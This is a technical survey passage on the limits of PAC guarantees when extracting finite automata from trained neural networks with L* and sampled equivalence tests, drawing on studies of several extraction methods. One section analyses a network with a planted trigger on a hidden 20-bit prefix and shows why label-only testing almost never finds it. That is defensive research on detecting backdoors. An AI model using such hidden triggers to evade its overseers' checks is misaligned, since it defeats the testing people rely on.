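Textbooks describe PAC guarantees as distribution-free, meaning that the user may run the procedure with any distribution and obtain the guarantee for that distribution. A single run does not give a guarantee for all distributions. No inexact automaton could satisfy such a guarantee, because if it disagrees with the network on even one string w, its error is 100% under a distribution that always produces w.

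The three-state machine for balanced parentheses has an error of 0.022% when all strings of length ten are equally likely, but if a user's strings all nest at least two deep, it is wrong every time. Hong and colleagues therefore call D the reference distribution and state that passing their test means agreement under D, not exact equivalence.

A guarantee for D can still carry over to another distribution D′ if the two are similar enough. Suppose that D′ gives no string more than c times the probability that D gives it. Let S be the disagreement set. Then

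error under D′ = Σ_{w∈S} D′(w) ≤ c · Σ_{w∈S} D(w) ≤ cε.

The constant c can be very large even when the two distributions look alike. Ye and colleagues draw strings by a simple rule. The program starts with the empty string, stops with probability μ at each step, and otherwise adds a random symbol. Over an alphabet Σ, a string of length n then has the probability μ((1 − μ)/|Σ|)^n. Let D use μ = 0.1, which gives strings of nine symbols on average, while the strings that matter follow the same rule with μ = 0.05 and have 19 symbols on average. The ratio of the two probabilities for a string of length n is

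½ · (0.95/0.90)^n.

This is 7.5 at length 50 and 111 at length 100, where the bound for ε = 0.01 is above 100% and therefore useless. The value keeps growing with n, so no finite c covers all strings.

The true error need not be as bad as that, because very long strings are also rare under D′, but it can still be large. A hypothesis that is wrong on every string with 44 or more symbols has an error of 0.97% under D, so the guarantee allows the procedure to accept it, but its error under D′ is 10.5%. If the user samples with μ = 0.05 and cares about μ = 0.1, the ratio never exceeds 2 and the error at most doubles, so sampling strings that are too long increases the error far less here than sampling strings that are too short. If D gives some strings no probability, as a sampler of length-ten strings does with every other length, the bound does not limit the error on them.

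The question of how to choose D rarely comes up in published experiments because the experimenter controls the distribution. In practical applications, the distribution of the inputs is unknown, as Marzouk (2020) observes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*.

### What δ measures

If a run with δ = 0.05 accepts an automaton, the guarantee does not imply that the probability of that automaton having an error above ε is at most 5%.

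Suppose a network over {a, b} accepts strings with an even number of b's, except that each string beginning with five a's has a fixed label chosen by a coin flip. Suppose also that D is uniform over strings of length 30, so that one string in 32 begins with five a's, and that L* stops if it needs more than 100 states. There are about 10^430 DFAs of up to that size over two symbols. D includes 2^25, or about 33.5 million, strings with random labels, and the chance that any given DFA labels more than 51% of them correctly is below 10^−2900. It is therefore practically certain that every hypothesis L* can propose is wrong on at least 49% of these strings and has a total error of at least 1.53%.

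Now suppose the user sets ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.05. Every hypothesis is then bad, though only slightly. The probabilities of passing each test add up to at most 4.4%, so on average at most 44 of 1,000 runs end with an accepted automaton, and the rest reach the limit. The guarantee holds because the probability of accepting a bad automaton is below 5%, but every automaton the procedure accepts is bad.

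The probability that an accepted automaton is bad depends on how often the procedure is run on networks it can learn. If half of the networks a user examines have small DFAs that L* always finds, and the other half are like the one above, about 4% of the accepted automata are bad. If only one network in 100 has a small DFA, about 81% are bad, even though ε, δ and the tests are the same. δ resembles the significance level of a statistical test, which limits how often a false claim survives but not what fraction of the surviving claims are false.

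The usual wording makes this mistake easy. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the guarantee as Pr(d(X′, X) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where X is the target language, X′ is the learner's output and d is the error under D. This is correct if the learner always outputs something, as L* does for a regular language when it has no limit on its states. It is false for the network above, where 95% of the runs output nothing that has passed a test. Hong and colleagues state their result conditionally, saying that if a test accepts an automaton, then with high probability the automaton agrees with the network well enough. But their proof bounds the probability that the test accepts and the automaton is bad, the same joint event as in Angluin's guarantee.

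Even for a regular language, 1 − δ describes the procedure over many runs. It does not change with what happens in a particular run, such as L* stopping at its first equivalence test with a one-state machine.

### A small error does not mean a similar automaton

Two DFAs that agree on every string have the same minimal form, so exact equivalence determines the structure of the smallest automaton, but a small error constrains that structure very little.

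Suppose a network over {0, 1} accepts exactly 1*, the strings that contain no 0, including the empty string. Under D, the length is uniform from 0 to 100 and each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The one-state automaton that rejects everything is wrong only on the strings of n ones. Each has probability (1/101) · 2^−n, and these probabilities add up to almost exactly 2/101, or 1.98%, so the automaton satisfies the PAC criterion at ε = 0.02. Yet it is wrong on every string the network accepts, and it misses the network's rule that a single 0 causes permanent rejection. The error is small only because strings without a 0 are rare under D.

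L* would not return this automaton, which rejects every string, because L* first queries the empty string and the network accepts it. After L* also queries `0`, `1`, `00` and `01`, its table is closed and consistent. Before the program has drawn any random strings, L* therefore produces the correct two-state DFA as its first hypothesis. The sampled test would probably also have caught the error, because with δ = 0.05 the first test has 185 strings and the one-state automaton passes it only 2.5% of the time. The bound does not use the information from the membership queries, so it would be the same for a learner that guessed its automata blindly and submitted them to the same tests.

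This makes the method better in practice than its guarantee, but the guarantee does not measure by how much. Membership queries give L* reliable information about the strings in its table, which are mostly short. If a network accepts only one secret string of 20 binary digits, the smallest DFA for its language has 22 states. A one-state DFA that rejects everything has an error of less than one in a million when all strings of that length are equally likely, so L* would return it almost every time. An accepted automaton can therefore be smaller than the true one by any factor if the missing states matter only for improbable strings.

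The experiments of da Silva and Yovine show a difference of this kind. When they extracted tree automata from a transformer for balanced brackets, the version of their method that treated ill-formed strings as rejected learned an automaton with 2 states, and the version that used the network's answers learned one with 53. They converted both automata into grammars, which agreed on every well-formed tree in the sample. The additional states concern ill-formed strings, which the first version rejected whatever the network answered. Someone who took the two-state automaton as a description of the transformer would wrongly conclude that it had learned the language of balanced brackets perfectly. The transformer accepted 4,464 of the tried strings with surplus closing brackets and 5,071 with surplus opening ones.

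A small error also does not guarantee that facts about the automaton hold for the network. Hong and colleagues check exactly whether a small change to an input sequence can alter their automaton's label. They warn that the network may still change its label at a nearby sequence where the automaton does not. The changed sequences may be very improbable under D, in which case the random test provides little evidence about them.

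### Agreement with the network and correctness on the task

The error under D measures disagreement between the automaton and the network, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the automaton matches the language the network was meant to learn. Marzouk distinguishes two measures that researchers use to evaluate extraction. One is how well the DFA predicts the network's labels on new strings, and the other is how often the extracted DFA is equivalent to the DFA that generated the training data. The second measure mixes failures of training with failures of extraction, and Marzouk suggests training and extracting several times to reduce the effect of chance in training.

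Matching the network can conflict with recovering the original language. If the network mislabels a few strings, an extraction method recovers the original language only by disagreeing with the network on them. A smaller ε makes the DFA more faithful to the network, including its faults, and can reduce how often the method recovers that language. It therefore suits someone looking for faults better than someone who wants a clean version of the rule.

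Ye and colleagues tested whether an extracted DFA resembles the original DFA or the noisy device it was learned from. They corrupted randomly generated DFAs in several ways and ran a variant of L* with sampled tests on the noisy devices. When the errors were random, the learned DFA was very often closer to the original DFA than the noisy device was. When the errors followed a rule, which they produced by combining the DFA with a machine that counts, the learned DFA was closer to the noisy device. The learner tends to leave out random errors because they have no structure that a small automaton could reproduce, whereas systematic errors do have such structure. The mistakes of trained networks are probably often systematic, as with the email network that accepted `25.net`, so an extracted DFA should be expected to contain them.

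A network can be accurate on a test set and still misclassify other sequences. Mayr and colleagues trained a recurrent network on file system logs that experts had labelled as normal or abnormal. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it classified 98.35% correctly and never classified an abnormal log as normal. But they also found sequences that the network classified as normal even though these contained symbols that appeared only in abnormal logs. An automaton that agreed perfectly with this network would make the same mistakes.

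If the network is wrong on 1% of strings and the automaton disagrees with the network on 1%, the automaton is wrong on at most 2%. It could be wrong on none if the disagreements fall exactly on the network's errors, because with two labels, disagreeing with a wrong answer gives the correct one. The 2% bound is valid only if both percentages refer to the same distribution. Usually they do not, since the test set resembles the training data and the extraction draws its strings from whatever sampler the user chose.

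Marzouk points out that no efficient pipeline can guarantee in general that training on random examples and then extracting an automaton gives a good approximation of the original language. Such a pipeline would learn DFAs from random examples alone, which Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic result rules out. L* with sampled tests does have a guarantee for every distribution, so the obstacle must lie in the training. For some languages and distributions, any efficient training method produces a network that has not learned the language, and a faithful extraction yields an automaton for what the network learned instead.

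### Behaviour and internal mechanism

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the network computes its outputs. Weiss and colleagues aim for a DFA that classifies sequences in a manner "observably equivalent" to the network, which is a claim about inputs and outputs. L* derives the DFA's states from labels alone, so the procedure doesn't show that any of them has a counterpart inside the network.

There is direct evidence that transformers can lack such a counterpart. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to predict the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. For five objects, a DFA can do this with 120 states, one per possible order, by updating the current order after each rearrangement. The researchers replaced internal vectors in the networks with vectors from a different input to see whether the prediction changed,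 and trained small classifiers to read the current order from the vectors. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

The transformers had learned one of two other methods. In the first, each layer combines neighbouring groups of rearrangements, so a position holds the combined effect of the last two rearrangements after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last eight after three. This works because the combined effect of the rearrangements does not depend on how they are bracketed. The second method first determines whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the orders, and then identifies the correct order among those left in a similar way to the first. Which method a network learned varied between training runs.

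Two networks that use different methods but both answer correctly have the same DFA, which doesn't describe the inner workings of either. The difference in method can still affect behaviour. Li and colleagues report that the choice of method sometimes considerably affects accuracy on long sequences. An extraction that sampled only short strings would miss this difference too.

Researchers have also used automata to describe the inside of a network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Giles and others in 1992 and Omlin and Giles in 1996 grouped the hidden vectors of recurrent networks and treated the groups as the states of an automaton. Such an automaton is a hypothesis about the network's representation, and one can test it by examining the vectors, but not by drawing a random sample of labels, however large.

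Access to a network's weights is not enough by itself to identify the algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the usual methods of interpreting networks from the inside did not lead to a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. Several parts of the same network could reproduce the behaviour, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states equally well under the methods' own criteria. Labels alone constrain the mechanism even less, because all algorithms that compute the same language give the same answers to every membership query and sampled test.

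## Why rare and long disagreements go undetected

A sampled equivalence test exposes an error only when one of its strings falls in the disagreement set. If that set has probability p under D, n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If the network and the automaton disagree on a set of strings with total probability p, a test that draws 1/p strings misses the set about 37% of the time, and one that draws 3/p strings misses it about 5% of the time. The first test at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 draws 369 strings, so it misses a disagreement set of probability 0.1% in 69% of runs and one of probability 0.01% in 96%.

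Neither miss breaks the guarantee, because both errors are below ε. A user who cares about them can lower ε, which requires more runs of the network. On the small network that Mayr and colleagues tested, a tolerance of one string in 20,000 added only a few seconds. But some disagreements, not all of them contrived, are so improbable under an ordinary sampling distribution that no sample of practical size reaches them.

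### Sparse languages

The three-state machine for balanced parentheses is wrong exactly on the balanced strings that nest at least two deep, provided that the network classifies those strings correctly. A short count gives their share among all strings of length n over the 28 symbols. Suppose that a string contains k pairs of parentheses. They can occupy C(n, 2k) different sets of positions, and letters fill the remaining positions in 26^(n−2k) ways. The parentheses themselves have Cat(k) balanced arrangements, where Cat(k) is the k-th Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for k = 1 to 5). Only one of these arrangements, `()()…()`, never nests. The probability is therefore

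28^(−n) Σ_{k≥2} C(n, 2k) (Cat(k) − 1) 26^(n−2k).

At length 4, the sum counts only one string, `(())`, out of 614,656. The next hypothesis is correct up to depth 2 and fails on strings that nest at least three deep. To count those strings, replace the 1 in the formula with 2^(k−1), the number of arrangements that stay within depth 2. The table gives the probability p of drawing a failing string for each hypothesis, and the number of samples (3/p) needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

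| Length | Balanced, at least 2 deep | Strings needed | Balanced, at least 3 deep | Strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 million | 0 | none suffice |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 66,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 222 million |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13,600 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 million |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1,190 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 102,000 |
| 54 | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 149 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,390 |
| 90 | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 115 | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 419 |

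Short random strings contain almost no parentheses, because only one symbol in 14 is a parenthesis. Longer strings contain more, so they nest more often, but their parentheses are less likely to balance. The probability that a random string is balanced and nests to depth 2 therefore peaks near length 90 and then declines slowly.

The choice of lengths therefore matters as much as the number of strings. The second test of a run has 439 strings at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. It rejects the three-state machine 9% of the time if the strings have length 10, 67% of the time at length 20, and almost always at length 54. Even at length 54, if each counterexample adds one level of depth, the third test rejects the next hypothesis 67% of the time. The fourth test, with 577 strings, rejects the one after that only about 7% of the time, so the run most often ends with an automaton that is correct up to depth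 3.

For some languages, longer random strings are less likely to expose an error. One example is the language of strings that repeat `10` zero or more times. After its first membership queries, L* proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string. A random string of length 2 exposes the error with probability 1/4, and a random string of length 20 does so with probability of about one in a million.

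*Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden (Zuurmond, 2024), reports a miss of this kind under less extreme conditions. Zuurmond trained LSTMs on several languages and extracted automata with sampled tests at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. One language consisted of strings over 31 symbols that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. In one run, L* returned an automaton that went back to its start state after a digit in the wrong place instead of rejecting the string for good, so it accepted strings in which a correct 12345 came later. Only 24 of 8,928 test strings (0.27%) had this pattern, so the automaton was well within the 1% tolerance.

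Zuurmond then ran the extraction 200 times, and 119 runs returned the automaton of the intended language. If the pattern was about as common among the strings the tests drew, the formula predicts a result of this size, since 369 strings miss a set of probability 0.27% about 37% of the time. After δ was reduced to 0.01, no run contained the error. The formula does not explain this, because the lower δ adds only 161 strings to each test, which should reduce the misses from 37% to about 24%. The second set of runs may have been small or may have differed in some other way.

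### A condition hidden in a prefix

A language can also have many accepted and many rejected strings and still differ from a simple hypothesis on almost none of them. Suppose a network over {0, 1} accepts strings with an even number of ones, except that it reverses its answer for every string that begins with one particular sequence of 20 bits. A deliberately planted trigger could have this form. The network's language is regular, and its smallest DFA has only 22 states, 20 to follow the prefix and two to track parity.

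L* first proposes the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of ones. If the test strings are random sequences of at least 20 bits, each begins with the special 20-bit prefix with probability 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first test has 5,299 strings and finds a counterexample about 0.5% of the time. A 95% chance of finding one requires 3.1 million strings. Each additional bit in the prefix doubles this number, so a 40-bit prefix requires more than 3 trillion.

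An error of one in a million is far below the tolerance, so the PAC guarantee holds even though the accepted automaton lacks the network's most unusual behaviour.

It is tempting to blame random sampling and look for a learner that chooses its strings more cleverly. An adversary argument rules this out for every learner that receives only labels. Suppose that someone picks the secret prefix at random from the 2^k sequences of k bits, and that the learner may choose each query in any way, using all earlier answers. As long as no query begins with the secret prefix, every answer is the one that the plain even-ones network would give. The answers then contain no information about which prefix is the secret one, so the learner's questions up to that point are the same for every secret. Each query begins with at most one sequence of k bits. The chance that any of q queries hits the secret is therefore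 at most

q / 2^k.

With 5,299 queries and k = 20, this bound is 0.5%, the same as for the random test. Choosing strings carefully can at best avoid testing the same prefix twice. To rule out such a prefix, a learner has to try all 2^k candidates. The bound does not depend on computing power, and it applies both to the membership queries of L* and to the systematic test suites that engineers use for hardware and software.

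The argument assumes that the learner has access only to labels. A recurrent network whose answers depend on the prefix must store information about it in its hidden state. After the first 19 bits of the prefix, its hidden vector must differ from the vector after another 19-bit string with the same number of ones, because the same next bits lead to different answers. A method that examines hidden vectors could detect this difference without ever completing the prefix, although the difference may be too small to detect.

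### Long strings

No probability distribution gives all strings the same probability, because there are infinitely many of them. Every sampling distribution gives little probability to long strings, in the sense that for any ε > 0 there is a length beyond which all strings together have probability less than ε.

Let D be any distribution over strings. The probabilities of all string lengths under D add up to 1, so for every ε > 0 there is a length m such that strings longer than m have total probability at most ε. Now let L be any language, and let F contain the strings of L that have length at most m. F is finite and therefore regular, since a DFA can store its strings as a tree. L and F differ only on strings longer than m, so a DFA for F has an error of at most ε under D.

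Every language has a DFA that satisfies the PAC criterion, including non-regular languages and even languages that no algorithm recognises, so passing the test does not show that the network's language is regular. For example, if the test strings are random strings of length 10, a seven-state DFA for balanced parentheses makes no errors, because a balanced string of that length cannot nest more than five deep.

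The theorem does not guarantee that the DFA is small. For example, a DFA that recognises all palindromes (strings that read the same in both directions) of length m over two symbols needs at least 2^(m/2) states, because it must have a different state for each possible first half of the string. That is 1,024 states for m = 20 and more than a million for m = 40. Counterexamples become rare at the same rate, since a random string of length 20 is a palindrome with probability 1/1,024.

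Zuurmond extracted automata from an LSTM trained on palindromes. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the procedure accepted an automaton at its 96th test, where the automaton and the LSTM agreed on all 6,954 strings. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, L* did not finish within five minutes. The automata generally classified short strings correctly but rejected most of the longer palindromes. Accuracy started to fall at around length 11, and running L* for more than 50 seconds hardly changed that length. Zuurmond leaves open whether the language or the training data caused this. The exponential growth in states and the increasing rarity of counterexamples would be enough to explain it.

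The theorem also allows errors to go undetected on strings the sampler rarely draws, such as long ones. With a stopping probability of 0.1, Ye and colleagues' sampler draws a string of at least n symbols with probability 0.9^n. A test of 369 strings therefore has a less than 5% chance of including any string with 85 or more symbols. If the network changes its behaviour at length 100, a test needs about 113,000 strings for a 95% chance of including one that long, and many more if only some long strings reveal the change.

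Such changes are plausible because networks are trained on only a limited range of lengths. The strings in the parentheses training sets of Weiss and colleagues had at most 73 symbols for the GRU and 81 for the LSTM, and nested at most 11 deep. The networks' behavior on longer or more deeply nested strings is an unintended result of training, but it is still part of the languages they accept.

Experimenters often set an explicit limit on string length in addition to the one that D implies. When da Silva and Yovine extracted automata from transformers, each run of the network took a lot of computation, so they set ε and δ to 0.05 and limited the random trees to depth 5, which kept every test string to a few dozen symbols at most. At these settings the first test has 74 trees, and if the disagreement set has probability 1%, the test misses it 48% of the time. A second transformer, which read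 its input only from left to right, rejected every non-empty input in their sample, and the extraction returned an automaton with one state. They call this result correct, but a test this small would often give the same result for a transformer that accepts some longer or less common strings.

An equivalence test with access to the hidden states can still miss long disagreements. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud cut the space of hidden vectors into regions with hyperplanes and compare the result with the hypothesis of L*. Their comparison covers strings only up to the greatest length in the training data, so it cannot find an error that appears only on longer strings.

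### Sampling against a search through hidden states

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues compared a random sampler with their own method, which builds a coarse automaton from the network's hidden states and checks it against the hypothesis. They tested both on the GRU and the LSTM trained on balanced parentheses. For each hypothesis, the sampler drew up to 1,000 uniformly random strings of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until it found a counterexample. Each method started with the same two strings and had 400 seconds for the whole extraction.

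| | GRU, hidden-state search | GRU, sampling | LSTM, hidden-state search | LSTM, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Seconds spent finding them | 50.5 | 33.0 | 46.8 | 290.5 |
| Greatest depth handled correctly | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on its training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |

The counterexamples also differed. For the GRU's second hypothesis, the search returned `(())` after 1.2 seconds, while the sampler took 32.6 seconds to find `(()i)ma`. The sampler's last counterexample for the LSTM had 24 symbols, mostly letters that don't affect the label. Only the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

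The agreement figures depend on the strings used to measure them. More than half of the training strings were balanced, some of them deeply nested, and on these strings the sampler's automaton for the GRU was wrong 13% of the time. On uniformly random strings of length 10, an automaton that is correct up to depth 2 is wrong about once in three million strings. A PAC test using that distribution would have accepted it at any tolerance a user is likely to choose. The sampler in this experiment was not a PAC test, because it had no ε or δ and never accepted a hypothesis. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each method finds counterexamples.

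### How much the order of lengths explains

The sampler started at the lengths where counterexamples are rarest, so it was likely to draw many strings before finding one. By the formula above, a sampler that draws 1,000 strings per length has a 41% chance of finding a counterexample to the three-state machine by the end of length 10, and a 57% chance by the end of length 11, after about 11,000 strings. The counterexample it found for the GRU had only seven symbols, and the chance of finding one that early is about 7%. For the next hypothesis, the chance doesn't pass one half until length 28.

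A sampler that drew only strings of length 54 would have a 50% chance of success after about 35 strings against the first of these hypotheses and about 320 against the second. Those 320 strings contain about 17,000 symbols, compared with about 400,000 for the sampler that starts at length 1. Most of that sampler's difficulty in getting past the first levels therefore came from the order in which it tried lengths.

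The times in the experiment suggest that the networks processed around 1,000 symbols per second. At that speed, the sampler for the GRU would have reached a length between 27 and 30 within the 400-second limit, with a 49% to 72% chance of success. It found nothing, whereas the sampler for the LSTM succeeded at length 24. The difference between depth 2 and depth 3 may therefore be due to luck rather than any difference between the networks.

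Deeper levels need even longer strings. At length 54, a random string is balanced and at least five deep with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶. At length 500, about one random string in 1,500 is balanced and at least eight deep, which is enough to refute an automaton that is correct up to depth 7. Uniform sampling could in principle have found counterexamples as deep as those from the search, but finding one this way would take about 750,000 symbols, or roughly ten minutes, whereas the slowest one from the search took 14 seconds. The strings would also be several times longer than any in the training sets, and the networks may no longer classify correctly at that length. Weiss and colleagues observed that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without making it generalise well, which is why their method always returns the shortest one available.

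The email network is harder for uniform sampling because choosing symbols uniformly rarely produces a valid address at any length. An address needs an @ sign, a dot and one of a few endings. A uniformly random string over the network's 38 symbols has all of these in the right places with a probability of at most about one in 7 million, reached near length 25. In 400 seconds, the sampler found nothing beyond the address that the experimenters had supplied. The search found seven further counterexamples, each within about eight seconds, including three strings that the network wrongly accepted, such as `2hs.net`.

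### Where sampling is enough, and where the search fails

The same research group also reported cases in which sampling works. The usual benchmark for automaton extraction is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over {0, 1} whose automata have at most five states. In the extended version of their article, Weiss and colleagues answered all equivalence queries with a random sampler that drew up to 1,000 strings per query. The sampler recovered all seven languages from the networks, taking about 10 seconds for each, compared with under 1 second for the search. Sampling also succeeded on many of their networks trained on random regular languages with five or ten states. In automata this small, a wrong transition usually affects a large share of all strings, and L* settles much of the rest with its membership queries.

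The search through hidden states has the opposite weakness. It begins with one region that covers all hidden vectors and divides it only when it finds a conflict, so at first it cannot distinguish a good hypothesis from a bad one. For these small languages, Weiss and colleagues therefore made the first division of the hidden space deliberately fine and also tested each hypothesis on 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting it. For three of the Tomita grammars, the first counterexample came from these random strings. Without both safeguards, the method in most settings accepted an automaton with about two states that agreed with the network on only 54% to 75% of random strings.

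The 2018 experiments used the fine first division but not the random strings, and the method still accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM that had learned a five-state language. Judging by the average over the three networks in that setting, the automaton was wrong on roughly a fifth of random strings, so a sampled test would have found an error within a handful of draws. Sampling easily finds errors that affect many strings, which a search that divides the hidden space too coarsely can miss, but it misses errors that affect very few strings.

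### Later comparisons

Results on the Tomita grammars reveal little about rare disagreements, because many different methods succeed on them. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata without queries. They record a network's hidden states on a fixed set of strings, arrange the records in a tree and merge similar states. Their automata agreed with the networks on 100% of the evaluation strings for all seven grammars, but they warn that an automaton built from too few records may reject strings that the network accepts. Their method has no equivalence test, yet it has the same sampling problem, which the Tomita grammars are too easy to reveal.

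Larger studies do not necessarily isolate the effect of the equivalence test either. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 recurrent networks and extracted 18,000 automata by grouping hidden states and another 3,600 with L*. The two methods construct and check automata differently, so either difference could explain a difference in their results.

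Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on the language of strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, and it classified all its training and test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton of the intended language. A user with a sampled test might well have accepted it and concluded that the network had learned the rule. After another 85 seconds, the search found the counterexample `aca11`, which the network accepted although it contains no digit above 1. More counterexamples followed, and after 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states and the search had not finished.

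Zuurmond's LSTM for this language also made mistakes, misclassifying 38 of 8,928 test strings (0.4%). Only five of the 200 runs with sampled tests returned an automaton that reproduced at least one of the network's errors. Most of the 119 runs that recovered the intended language did so by missing those errors. The resulting automata described the network slightly inaccurately, and someone using them to check whether the network had learned the rule would have been reassured that it had.

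These two networks were not the same, and the white-box search took nearly a minute and a half to find one string. Strings of its form, three letters followed by `11`, make up about 0.06% of all strings of length five over the 31 symbols. A sampler that drew 1,000 random strings of that length would draw at least one of them almost half the time, although the network does not misclassify all of them. Sampling many short strings could sometimes have found this kind of error faster than the search did.

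*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) takes a third approach. It treats the network as a black box, as the sampled test does, but uses conformance testing, in which the current hypothesis helps to determine which strings to try. Such a test can concentrate on states that uniform strings seldom reach. In the parentheses example, it could start from a string that leads to depth 2 and continue from there, whereas a uniform sampler would first have to produce that string by chance. It has no such advantage in the example with the hidden 20-bit prefix, because no state in the two-state hypothesis leads towards the prefix. The bound q/2^k applies to it as to any other learner that sees only labels.

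## Choosing the distribution the test strings come from

A sampled test is likely to find a disagreement only if the sampling distribution D gives enough probability to the strings on which the network and the automaton disagree. No distribution can make all strings equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, and zero probabilities would add up to 0, but the total must be 1. Every sampler therefore makes some strings more likely than others, and the first decision in designing one is how long the strings should be.

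### How the sampler picks lengths

The nearest substitute is to make all strings up to some maximum length equally likely. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible strings by the size of the alphabet, so nearly all of the probability falls on strings near the maximum length. With the 28-symbol alphabet of the parentheses example, 96% of the strings of up to ten symbols have exactly ten. With a two-symbol alphabet and a maximum length of 20, an automaton that is wrong on every string of up to ten symbols and right on all longer ones has an error of only 0.1%.

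A sampler can instead draw the length first, uniformly between 0 and the maximum, and then draw a uniformly random string of that length. The error is then the average of the error rates at the individual lengths, so the same automaton has an error of 52%. This method often repeats short strings. With a maximum length of 20, 19% of the draws come from the 15 binary strings of up to three symbols, and L* has usually queried most of those already. A program that stores labels doesn't have to run the network on them again.

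The stopping rule that Ye and colleagues use, which ends the string with a fixed probability μ at each step, sets no maximum length and gives every string some probability, but it produces few long strings. With μ = 0.1, a string of 100 or more symbols appears about once in 38,000 draws. A user who suspects faults on long strings can make the probabilities fall more slowly with length, for instance by giving length n the probability 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). These probabilities add up to 1, and a string has at least n symbols with probability 1/(n + 1), so about one draw in 101 has 100 symbols or more. With lengths cut off at 10,000, the average length is 8.8 symbols, slightly less than the stopping rule's 9, so the test takes about as much computation. But half of the draws are the empty string, and only 9% have ten or more symbols, compared with 35% under the stopping rule.

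### Strings like those the network will meet

A user of a deployed network cares most about the inputs it receives in operation. Marzouk gives the example of a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and objects to extraction methods that treat "I am happy" and "Be to tree" as equally important. If the user has a log of real inputs, the test can sample from it. Each hypothesis must be tested on strings that were not used to test earlier ones, so a run with ten tests at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 can use up 6,813 log entries.

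If the test strings come from the training data, a DFA that agrees with the network on them may describe the intended language and miss the network's faults, because the network was fitted to those strings and is more likely to be right on them than elsewhere. The 2023 TAYSIR competition produced an example. The organizers gave participants trained networks and the data used for validation during training, then compared the extracted models with the networks on other sequences (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which extracted an 18-state DFA from an LSTM. The DFA was wrong on 0.0002% of the unseen sequences, about one in 500,000. Yet a stronger search found many counterexamples to it, and the hypothesis grew substantially.

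For another network in the competition, a 200-state DFA had an error of 0.12% on the unseen sequences. A 7,708-state DFA agreed with the network on every validation string the participants had, but its error on the unseen sequences was still 0.075%, more than half that of the smaller DFA.

A language model trained on real inputs can generate as many new strings as the tests need, whereas a log of real inputs is finite. The tests will rarely check the kinds of strings that the model rarely generates, including adversarial inputs. The tests can miss further errors if the generator is the network being tested, because it mostly produces strings to which it assigns high probability. If the hypothesis wrongly accepts strings to which the network assigns almost no probability, the tests may never include one.

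The test distribution can also come from the network's own output. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020) considers a network that gives each string a score between −1 and 1, where the sign is the label and the size is the confidence, and it weights each disagreement in proportion to the confidence. The paper assumes that the confidences have a finite sum, so that they can be scaled to serve as probabilities, and that the user has a formula for them or for an upper bound on them. Without such a formula, all the weight could be on a single string that no learner would find without an exponentially long search. This distribution gives little weight to strings on which the network is undecided, so it suits a user who mainly wants the automaton to match the network where it is confident.

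### Strings near the boundary of the language

Many networks make their mistakes on strings that are almost in the language. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides training and test sets for 1,800 regular languages. Some test sets contain random strings, and others contain pairs of strings that differ by one inserted, deleted or replaced symbol, with only one of the two in the language. Simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers generally did worse on the pairs. The researchers conclude that good results on random strings can mislead people into believing that a network has learned the rule. Similarly, in extraction, a DFA for the intended language can pass a uniformly random test even though the network misclassifies strings near that language's boundary.

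A sampler can produce examples near the boundary between accepted and rejected strings by editing accepted ones. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) uses this method for some of its negative training examples. Half the time, the program draws a length and then a uniformly random string of that length, which for many languages is so unlike an accepted string that the network learns little from it. The other half of the time, it applies a random, usually small, number of edits to an accepted string. It then discards any result that is in the language. An equivalence test can skip this last step because it needs both accepted and rejected strings, and the network labels them.

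*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) generates harder negative examples in two ways. One limits the edit distance from an accepted string to a quarter of the string's length, and the other picks strings that come close to satisfying the language's structural rules. The second method requires knowing those rules, which are not available to a user extracting an unknown language.

The accepted strings can come from a stock of valid examples or from the hypothesis itself. Let c(q, i) be the number of strings of length i that lead from state q of the hypothesis to an accepting state. Then c(q, 0) is 1 if q accepts and 0 otherwise, and

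c(q, i) = Σ_a c(q·a, i − 1),

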